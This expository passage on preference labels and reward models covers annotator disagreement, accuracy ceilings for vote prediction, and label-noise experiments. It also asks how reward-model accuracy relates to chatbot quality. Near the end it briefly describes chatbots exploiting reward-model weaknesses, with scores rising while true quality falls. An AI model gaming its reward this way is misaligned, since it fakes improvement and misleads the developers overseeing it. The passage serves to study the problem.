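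Kraus and Kroll warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked hard to label television violence consistently. The researchers' scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them together.

In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, people still disagreed a lot after careful preparation. Eighty participants saw an example, did a practice question and passed an attention check, then judged whether questions from PRISM called for an answer based on opinions or values. Their agreement was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement. The questions were probably harder than usual, because Kraus and Kroll had picked ones on which two automatic filters disagreed. They treat the spread of answers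 as information about users, but they didn't measure how consistent each participant was, so some of it may still be noise.

### What a single label hides

Suppose four annotators all choose the 53-word response about the necklace. The first clicked without reading. The second wrongly thought the longer response contained a false claim. The third likes short answers. The fourth thought the user wanted a quick reply, but the user wanted help with the decision. The dataset records the same label four times, and the annotators count as agreeing perfectly.

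| Reason for the choice | If the annotator sees the pair again | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Switches half the time | Reading the responses |
| Error | Probably chooses the same response | Checking the claim |
| Taste | Probably chooses the same response | A change of taste |
| Misread prompt | Probably chooses the same response | Learning what the user wanted |

Repeating the question would therefore expose only the first annotator, and only half the time. The other three could give the same label every time, so to tell them apart, a developer would have to check the facts and ask how they had read the prompt.

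## How accurate are the predictors, and how accurate could they be?

In tests from 2026, with ties excluded, the best predictors picked the response a person had chosen in roughly 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the test set. Random guessing would get 50%. No predictor can be right every time when people disagree, and the more evenly they split on each pair, the lower the highest possible accuracy.

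### Recent votes on Arena

Arena has an unreleased reward model with 32 billion parameters, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the model's scores with Arena votes kept out of its training. It also tested a public reward model with eight billion parameters, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Every pair in the test had a winner.

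| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The samples are small, so each figure has a margin of error of four to eight points. A language model sorted the prompts into categories, and Li and colleagues kept the prompts it classified with the highest confidence, so the pairs aren't a random sample of Arena votes. Both reward models did best on mathematics, perhaps because a wrong answer often settles the choice.

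Arena's model is four times as large as the public one and was presumably trained on votes from the same site, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training on that site's votes.

### The PPE dataset

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 Arena votes on pairs of responses from 20 popular chatbots. The researchers favored chatbots that developers had already tuned with RLHF, because they expected these chatbots' responses to be harder for reward models to judge.

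Frick and colleagues began with about 50,000 votes, sampled so that each chatbot appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, conversations containing personal information and conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, then took 16,038 pairs of responses from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. English accounts for 8,842 of the pairs, Chinese for 1,823 and Russian for 1,779. The dataset includes ties, but Frick and colleagues exclude them when they calculate accuracy.

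The highest accuracy in 2024 was 68.6%, from a combination of several LLM judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better response. GPT-4o alone reached 67.7%, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. With this many pairs, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

The same combination of judges ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Each chatbot appeared in more than a thousand pairs, so mistakes on individual pairs largely cancelled out. A predictor that gets nearly a third of votes wrong can still be good at comparing chatbots.

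Predictors can get about a third of pairs wrong even when inconsistent voters aren't the cause. PPE also has pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong, according to an automatic check such as running the code, so the labels contain no human disagreement. On these pairs, the best predictor in 2024 chose the correct response only 69% of the time on average. The pairs were hard by design, since Frick and colleagues mostly dropped prompts that a chatbot answered correctly more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

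More recent results on the human votes cover only the Chinese part of PPE. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, reported an accuracy of 82.3% on about 1,200 pairs, compared with 79.6% for the best reward model they tested. Their system prompts a language model with 235 billion parameters to list the main differences between two responses and write criteria suited to those differences, each with a weight *w*. The model then gives each criterion a verdict *v* from −2 (B is much better) to 2 (A is much better), and a separate calculation combines them:

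score = sum of (*w* × *v*) / sum of *w*.

A positive score favors A. The system runs every comparison in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two results match.

Listing the differences helped a little; accuracy fell to 80.6% without it. The general instructions for writing criteria mattered more. Accuracy was 74.6% with the original version, before Jia and colleagues refined the instructions by testing many versions on about 2,000 other labeled pairs. They never trained the judge, but they did fit its instructions to human choices.

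The 82.3% isn't comparable with the 68.6% from 2024, because the language is different and because Jia and colleagues used several strong LLM judges and human reviewers to mark obvious label errors in the votes. If the reported accuracy excludes the pairs they marked, it will be higher than on the original votes, especially for predictors that resemble the judges.

### Responses that use personal information

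People's preferences are harder to predict when the responses differ in how they use personal information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested predictors on the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one response "much better". The paper's own predictor was right 72.8% of the time, with a margin of error of at least five points.

To build it, the researchers showed a language model ten labeled pairs at a time and asked for criteria that might explain people's choices. They merged the suggestions into about a dozen features, such as the number of headings and whether a response assumed too much about the user. They then fit a logistic regression to weight the features and tested it on people whose choices weren't in the training data. Headings and length had the largest weights, followed by how relevant the stored facts were to the question.

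GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge, was right 58.1% of the time, or 59.6% when the prompt included the criteria. Always choosing the response without personal information would have been right 55.0% of the time. The judge picked the personalized response in 67.2% of pairs, while participants preferred it in 45.0%. Much of the judge's error therefore came from overrating personalization.

The researchers' predictor was 72.8% accurate on average, but it was much more accurate when it was confident. Its accuracy was 83.7% on the half of pairs where its probabilities were furthest from 50%, and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. The average can therefore combine pairs that are easy to predict with others where the predictor does little better than guessing.

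### The same reward model on different tests

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of predictor. The public reward model that scored 59.6% on everyday Arena questions scored 76.4% on the Chinese part of PPE. A related model, built on Llama instead of Qwen, scored 79.6% on the Chinese pairs but 58.8% in the memory study.

| Test set | Pairs | What the test leaves out | Best accuracy | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
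|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Arena questions (2026) | 376 | Ties | 74.2% | 59.6% (Qwen) |
| Memory study (2026) | 291 | Ties and slight preferences | 72.8% | 58.8% (Llama) |
| PPE, Chinese part (2026) | about 1,200 | Probably ties; label errors marked | 82.3% | 76.4% (Qwen), 79.6% (Llama) |
| PPE, all languages (2024) | 16,038 including ties | Ties | 68.6% | released later |

A lack of training data probably doesn't explain the low scores. Jia and colleagues put the Skywork training set at 26 million preference pairs, about five times as many as Arena's model had. Skywork's pairs may have been less like everyday Arena questions, or the cleaned Chinese labels may be easier to predict. PPE has also been public since 2024, and Frick and colleagues warned that its pairs could leak into training data.

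These comparisons include no LLM judge newer than GPT-5.2, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models could predict people's choices.

### Predicting votes without reading the responses

Votes are partly predictable from the prompt and the names of the two chatbots. The model in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* scores 130 chatbots on each prompt without using their responses. For example, it predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would beat GPT-4o on arithmetic but lose to it on suspenseful horror stories.

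The researchers trained versions of this model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. When predicting new votes, the best version's gain over a single overall leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's gain over a coin toss. They measured these gains in log loss, so they don't translate directly into pairwise accuracy.

One version also predicts ties and votes for "both bad". It compares each chatbot with an imaginary bad one whose strength is fixed at 1. If the real chatbots have strengths *s* and *t* on a prompt, the chance of a "both bad" vote is 1 / (1 + *s* + *t*). That chance is a third when both strengths are 1, and a tenth when they are 4 and 5.

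The researchers tested the predictions on Arena in January 2025 by sending each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. This system earned an Arena score of 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single chatbot available to it. That 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two.

A reward model should do better than this kind of prediction because it has the text of the responses. But its accuracy on pairs from unequal chatbots may come partly from recognizing the stronger chatbot's style. Li and colleagues tested how well they could predict, from 18 chatbots' results on standard benchmarks alone, which of two responses Arena's reward model would score higher. The predictions were right for 73% of coding pairs and 64% of mathematics pairs. These figures measure agreement with a reward model, not with people, and they exclude the closest pairs and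 those where both responses scored poorly.

### Deriving the accuracy ceiling

Suppose that a share *p* of people would choose response A, and the test contains the choice of one person picked at random. A predictor that knows *p* but nothing about the voter should always pick the more popular response. It will be right with probability

max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

This is the accuracy ceiling for the pair. Even a perfect understanding of both responses wouldn't raise it, because the remaining uncertainty is about who votes and how they choose on that occasion.

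Two people picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a predictor can match a randomly chosen person's preference at most 70% of the time, by always picking A. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, because each has a 30% chance of preferring B. A predictor can therefore exceed the rate of human agreement even if it has no more information than people do about which response is better.

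Researchers often report average agreement but not *p* for each pair. To get from one to the other, let *m* be the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so that *m* is the ceiling for the pair. Its agreement *a* is *m*² + (1 − *m*)², which rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*m* − 1)². Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

For a whole dataset, this formula gives the highest ceiling that the average agreement allows. The actual ceiling equals that value only if people divide in the same proportions on every pair. It is lower when agreement varies between pairs, because the square root rises more slowly as agreement increases.

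The ceiling can't be lower than the average agreement. The two are equal when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, because *m* equals *a* on both kinds of pair. On any other pair, *m* is larger than *a*.

An average agreement of 63% is compatible with different accuracy ceilings. If people divide about 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, the ceiling is about 75.5%. If they are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 63%.

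| Average agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 70.0% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 68% | 68% | 80.0% |
| 73% | 73% | 83.9% |
| 77% | 77% | 86.7% |

The derivation assumes that votes are independent and come from the same population that supplies the test labels. The 63% agreement in the HH-RLHF project doesn't meet this condition because it was between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers had all agreed with each other and the researchers had preferred different responses, a predictor could have matched every crowdworker's label.

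The highest possible accuracy also rises if the predictor is given information about the voter. Suppose 70% of people always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. A predictor without that information can be right at most 70% of the time, while one given each voter's preference can always be right.

For the same reason, the rate at which people repeat their own choices isn't a ceiling on accuracy. The memory study presents its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% of clear preferences that participants repeated three days later. If each person's two choices were independent, with the same probabilities both times, 73.9% would be the rate of agreement between those choices, and the ceiling on predicting one of them could be as high as 84.6%.

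The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate the minimum agreement between voters from a predictor's accuracy. This is useful for Arena, which has only one vote per pair. If the true accuracy of Arena's reward model on everyday questions is 74.2%, the ceiling must be at least that high, and two voters would agree at least 0.742² + 0.258² ≈ 62% of the time on average. Allowing for the margin of error lowers this minimum to about 58%. For the mathematics pairs, an accuracy of 87.5% implies agreement of at least 78%.

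### A ceiling for graphic designs

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ceiling on accuracy for a related task, in which professional designers chose between graphic designs made by image generators. Five designers judged each of 4,320 pairs on one of nine criteria, such as typography or color harmony. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%.

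Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of designers who sided with the majority:

(1.0 × 0.173) + (0.8 × 0.361) + (0.6 × 0.466) ≈ 0.741.

They describe this as how often one designer matches the majority of the other four, but the calculation includes each designer's own vote in the majority. With only five voters, this makes a large difference. If all five voted by coin toss, on average 69% of them would be in the majority, although no predictor could be right more than half the time.

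They also give a ceiling of 76.7%, for a predictor that is right on every pair where at least four of the five people agree and on half of the others. This ceiling has a similar problem, because five coin tosses produce a majority that large 37.5% of the time. If all five people chose by tossing a coin, the same calculation would again give a ceiling of 69%.

If a designer's own vote is left out, the figure is much lower: a designer agrees with the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a match. When the vote splits three to two, the other four votes are tied for each designer on the winning side and three to one against each designer on the losing side.

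The splits also show how often two designers agree. Five designers form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six when it is four to one, and four when it is three to two. The average agreement is 57.6%, so the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%. Predicting the majority of five can be easier, because a majority is more likely than a single vote to favor the more popular design. Under the same assumptions, that ceiling could be as high as 83%.

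The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained matched the majority 61.1% of the time, while none of the nine existing models they tested exceeded 54.3%. It looks at both designs together, and was 2.8 points more accurate than their best model that scored each design separately. It falls 13 points short of their 74.1% ceiling, which is how often a typical designer matches the majority when the designer's own vote is included. Leaving out that vote lowers the figure to 60%, which is about as accurate as the model. The model could still improve, since it was right on only 65.3% of the unanimous pairs, and most of those verdicts probably reflect a real preference.

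### The 86.9% result

In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported much higher accuracy on Arena data than the other results show. Their fine-tuned Llama-3-70B model correctly predicted A, B or a tie 86.9% of the time on data from the LMSYS contest. The next best model, Gemma-2-27B, reached 84.8%, and GPT-4 without fine-tuning reached 78.3%.

Three-way accuracy should normally be lower than accuracy without ties. If 45% of voters would choose A, 30% would choose B and 25% would call a tie, the best three-way predictor is right 45% of the time. If ties are excluded, A gets 45 of every 75 remaining votes, so the highest possible accuracy rises to 60%. Yet GPT-4's three-way accuracy of 78.3% is more than ten points higher than the 67.7% that GPT-4o, a later model, scored on PPE without ties.

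The result is also hard to reconcile with the contest scores. A predictor with 86.9% accuracy could give its choice a probability of 86.9% every time and split the remainder between the other two labels. Its log loss would be

−0.869 log 0.869 − 0.131 log 0.0655 ≈ 0.48.

This is about half the log loss of the contest's 79th-place entry, which was 0.99. Yang and colleagues report a log loss of 0.79 for the same model, which is possible if the model was much too confident when it was wrong. Their two smallest models had accuracies of 72.3% and 75.1% but log losses of 1.27 and 1.35, worse than the 1.10 from giving each outcome equal probability.

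For a predictor to reach 86.9% accuracy, two Arena voters would also have to give the same verdict on the same pair at least 76% of the time, with a tie counted as a third verdict. This figure comes from the chance that two voters agree, which is the sum of the squares of the shares of voters choosing each verdict. In the 2024 comparison of trained annotators with members of the public, the two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs. The 86.9% result is weak evidence of what predictors can achieve on Arena votes until another team reproduces it.

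## What do unreliable labels do to a reward model?

As the share of randomly wrong labels grows, a reward model's predictions of people's choices become less confident long before they become much less accurate. Labels that are consistently wrong in one direction do more damage, because they train the model to predict the opposite of what people prefer. Researchers test these effects by deliberately corrupting some labels and measuring how the trained model changes.

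### Swapping labels at random

Wu ran such a test alongside the choice-blindness experiment. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on each version of the data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Wu used models with 86 million and two billion parameters, both far smaller than the reward models developers use in practice.

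For each test pair, Wu subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. The smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of the training labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

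Swapping labels changed the model's rankings more than the small drop in accuracy suggests. With 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed its ranking of the two responses on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Most of these were probably close pairs, where one person's label is a poor guide to which response is better. With 30% swapped, the model reversed its ranking on 20.4% of pairs and accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

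The model also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). A model can't learn a preference for length from random labels, so this tendency presumably came from the pretrained network.

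Large labelling errors occur outside experiments. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that Li's contest team used for its pseudo-labels. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Why accuracy falls so slowly

Suppose a share *p* of people prefer response A, and someone then swaps a random share *s* of the labels. The share of labels that favor A becomes

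*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s* = ½ + (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − ½).

If *p* is above one half, this share also stays above one half until *s* reaches 50%. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore still score A higher, and its accuracy wouldn't fall. But the score gap that best fits the labels shrinks, because the labels are more evenly divided.

| Labels swapped | Best-fitting gap if 90% prefer A | Best-fitting gap if 60% prefer A | Accuracy lost by Wu's smaller model |
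|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 0.41 | |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.32 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.24 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.16 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 points |

Under this formula, the gap halves when 19% of labels are wrong if 90% of people prefer A, and when 25% are wrong if people are almost evenly split. The smaller model's 16% is close to the formula's prediction. The larger model's 33% is above the formula's maximum of 25%, so its scores didn't simply match the rates in the labels.

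In practice, swapped labels lower accuracy because the data are limited. For pairs on which people are nearly evenly split, swapping a share *s* of labels multiplies the information in each label by (1 − 2*s*)². If 30% are swapped, each label carries 16% as much information, so Wu's 160,800 labels carried roughly as much information as 26,000 unswapped ones. A model trained on 26,000 pairs can still be fairly accurate.

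Wu's confidence figures fit this explanation. With the original labels, the model was both right and highly confident on 39.0% of test pairs. With half the labels swapped, that share fell to almost zero, while the share on which it was confidently wrong didn't rise.

HH-RLHF contained unreliable labels before Wu swapped any. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. That estimate may be too low. If every pair had one correct label and all annotators made mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that about 24% of labels were wrong.

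### When do smaller gaps matter?

If every score gap shrinks by half, the ranking of responses stays the same. A developer who uses the model to pick the best of several responses would get the same choices, and one who needs larger gaps could double all the scores.

Small gaps between scores can matter more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects how quickly the chatbot changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives a chatbot's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can then produce a better chatbot in the same time. They confirmed this in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters.

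Wu tested how swapped labels affect best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used each reward model to select one response per prompt. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model was also used for the selection, the best of 64 scored 0.335 higher than a random response. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it was about zero at 50%.

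This is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. The model trained on the original labels was one of the models being compared and was also used to score them, so it was bound to win. The test measures how far the other models' choices moved away from that model's choices, and people might not have judged them worse by the same amount. The result at 50% is also what we would expect from labels that contain no information. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem, since accuracy had fallen by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

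Wu also notes that every reward model, even the one trained on random labels, gave its picks higher scores as N increased. The highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are random numbers, so a developer can't use a rising reward score as evidence that the responses are improving.

### Reversing the closest pairs

In another test, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap instead of at random. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing those with the largest gaps did little more damage than random reversals. The smaller model changed its preferred response on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap reversals, 23% after the large-gap reversals, and 20.4% after the random ones. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more harmful than the same number of errors on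 clear ones.

But reversing every close label is very different from the errors people make on close pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more accurate response in a large group of similar pairs. If tired annotators start choosing at random, the labels become 50–50 and the model learns nothing from them. If someone reverses every label, only 40% favor the more accurate response and the model learns to prefer the less accurate one. Real annotators would produce this result only if they all shared a bias against the better response, such as a liking for a confident tone that often goes with mistakes.

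The result is also puzzling because, by the same calculation, reversing clear pairs should do more harm. Reversing labels split 60–40 moves the share favoring the better response by 20 points, while reversing labels split 90–10 moves it by 80. Wu suggests that close pairs supply more of the training signal, which is true before the reversal because the Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on pairs the model doesn't yet separate. After the reversal, however, the clear pairs produce the largest gradients because their labels contradict the model most strongly.

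The explanation may be how Wu identified close pairs, which the paper doesn't describe. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so Wu can't have measured how evenly people were split. If the score gaps came from a reward model, a small gap means only that the model scored the two responses alike. People may have clearly preferred one of them for a reason the model's scores didn't reflect. Reversing those labels would then train the model to favor the response people liked less, on the pairs where it most needed correcting.

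Other researchers describe label errors that fall between random swaps and complete reversal. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes in preference data depend on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes a test in which labels were likely to flip by chance in close cases but rarely did in clear ones. Its training method coped well with the flipped labels. However, those labels recorded which of two pairs showed the stronger preference, so the test provides little evidence about labels that record which response is better.

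Theory gives another reason to expect less trouble from data with clear preferences. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied how much true reward a developer loses by always taking the response that an imperfect reward model scores highest. If *e* is the average squared error in the scores, the loss is at most a constant times

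*e*^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α is close to 1 if people nearly always have a clear preference for the best response and 0 if nothing is known about how clear their preferences are. Leaving out the constant, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.22 when α is 0, 0.10 when α is 0.5 and 0.01 when α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a small mistake in the scores is then unlikely to change which response comes first. These are upper limits, so actual losses may be much smaller.

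### Slightly wrong ratings and random ones

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested two kinds of labeling error on HelpSteer2 comparisons, which have seven levels from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (a tie) to 3 (A is much better). In one version of the data, they moved some labels up or down one level with equal probability. In the other, they replaced labels with a random level. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of whether a reward model scores a better response above a worse one.

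| Labels changed | RewardBench: moved one level | RewardBench: random | RM-Bench: moved one level | RM-Bench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm, while replacing every label at random left the model about as accurate as guessing. The main reason is probably that a one-level move can never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can only turn "much better" into "better". Upward and downward moves also tend to cancel out over many pairs.

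A label replaced with a random level favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses only about 11% of them and turns another 4% into ties. Counting reversals makes the RewardBench results easier to compare with Wu's, where every swapped label was a reversal. Replacing half of the labels reversed about 21% of them and lowered RewardBench accuracy by 8.6 points, compared with a 2.5-point drop in Wu's experiment when 20% were swapped. The experiments used different models, datasets and tests, so the percentages alone can't explain the difference.

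Random labels also reduced accuracy more on some subjects than on others. Replacing half of the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions only from 89.7% to 87.8%, but reduced accuracy on reasoning from 80.4% to 61.9%. Safety pairs may differ in obvious ways, such as whether the response refuses, so a model could learn them from fewer correct labels.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Moving all the labels gave a better RewardBench score than moving 75% of them, which makes sense only if scores vary by a few points between training runs.

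Afsharrad and colleagues credit the stability to their training method, which learns where the boundaries between the levels lie. But they didn't run the same test on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which might have done as well, since moving "better" to "slightly better" doesn't change which response won. They also call the one-level moves "systematic", but each move was random. They didn't test errors that don't cancel out, such as those annotators would make if they all overrated confident responses by one level.

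### How do reward models score divided pairs?

People often want different things from a response, so not all disagreement comes from random errors. Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't do this reliably.

One study trained eight-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out response pairs from each dataset. One version learned from a single combined label per pair, and the other from each annotator's label separately. The second version should have an advantage, because a pair with two votes for each response would teach it to give both responses similar scores.

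The Bradley-Terry model was less confident when trained on all the individual labels than when trained on combined labels. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability it gave its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses did not help identify pairs on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2 with combined labels, and 0.44 and 0.49 with all labels. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

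Another of their models, which predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness marks, separated the groups somewhat better on average. Its gap was 1.57 marks on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. But the gap was 1.34 on the most strongly divided pairs, larger than on divided pairs overall. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as making "decisive decisions over divisive preferences".

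A reward model can reasonably favor one response even when people disagree. A pair with three votes for A and one for B can count as divided, and a model would be right to give A a 75% chance. The model's mistake is failing to recognize which pairs are divisive. This is hard to learn from MultiPref, which has only about 10,000 pairs, and harder still for a model that scores each response without seeing the other. Such a model can give detailed answers high scores in general, but it can't record that some people dislike them.

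LLM judges have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues prompted one to choose a winner or call a tie, and it chose a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer a risky request or refuse, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who relied on this judge would often penalize chatbots for refusing requests that many people wanted them to refuse.

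Even accurate score gaps wouldn't fully protect people with minority preferences. If 55% of people prefer a long answer about the necklace and 45% prefer a short one, a perfect Bradley-Terry model scores the long answer 0.2 higher. Best-of-N would pick the long answer every time if nothing else differed. Reinforcement learning also pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores higher, so a small majority among annotators can determine what all users get.

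### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

Frick and colleagues tested this directly in 2024 by tuning the same chatbot with nine reward models and asking Arena users to judge the results. The chatbot, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them all, and its top-scoring response to each prompt became the "chosen" response in a training pair. The "rejected" response came from a random position in that reward model's ranking.

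Frick and colleagues then tuned nine copies of the chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes between the tuned copies and some untuned chatbots, without knowing which was which.

| Reward model used for tuning | Parameters | Change in the chatbot's Arena score |
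|---|---|---|
| Athene (larger) | 70 billion | +38 |
| Athene (smaller) | 8 billion | +31 |
| InternLM2 (smaller) | 7 billion | +26 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | +11 |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 8 billion | −2 |
| Skywork, built on Gemma | 27 billion | −5 |
| InternLM2 (larger) | 20 billion | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | −6 |

The best reward model raised the chatbot's score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. The score fell slightly with four of the nine reward models, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so these drops may be due to chance. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, finished last, and the seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

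Pairwise accuracy on PPE's Arena votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. The two most accurate reward models, both from the Athene family, produced the two best chatbots. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with these results, probably because mistakes on individual pairs cancel out in a ranking but still affect training. Among these nine models, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse chatbot.

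A reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt seemed to matter more than its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues compared reward models by their accuracy on these categories, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

The correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for Frick and colleagues having compared dozens of measures and reported the best. The test may also have favored accuracy on Arena votes, because most of the tuning prompts and all of the final judgments came from Arena too. Frick and colleagues caution that the results apply to one chatbot and one tuning method.

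### Studies with simulated judges

Votes are expensive, so most studies of this question use a second reward model in place of people. In an early example, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. It treated each model in turn as the true judge of quality and measured how much of the possible improvement a chatbot achieved when optimized for one of the others.

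The correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N only picks from responses the chatbot already writes, while reinforcement learning can lead the chatbot to write new kinds of response, and the reward model's accuracy may be different on those. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different chatbots.

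A simple model shows what we might expect accuracy to mean. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Let *d* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. A response that scores one point higher is then better by *d* points on average, and the reward model's accuracy at ranking two responses is

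½ + arcsin(√*d*) / π.

At 75% accuracy, *d* is 0.5, so about half of any improvement in the score is real. At 60% accuracy only about a tenth of it is real, and at 90% about nine tenths.

Wen and colleagues' results often departed from this relationship. Stronger optimization sometimes kept improving true quality, but sometimes true quality began to fall while the score continued to rise. The simple model can't produce a fall because its errors are unrelated to the response. Real errors often follow a pattern, such as overrating long answers, and a chatbot can learn to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy but very different weaknesses.

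More recent studies found weaker correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the chatbots tuned with it. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before choosing, and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one of these, HelpSteer3, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. A measure that also checked the models' reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with chatbot quality on the same benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting chatbot's quality the "proxy gap", and reports that its own test of personal preferences predicts that quality better than other benchmarks do.

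### When are a reward model's errors harmless or helpful?

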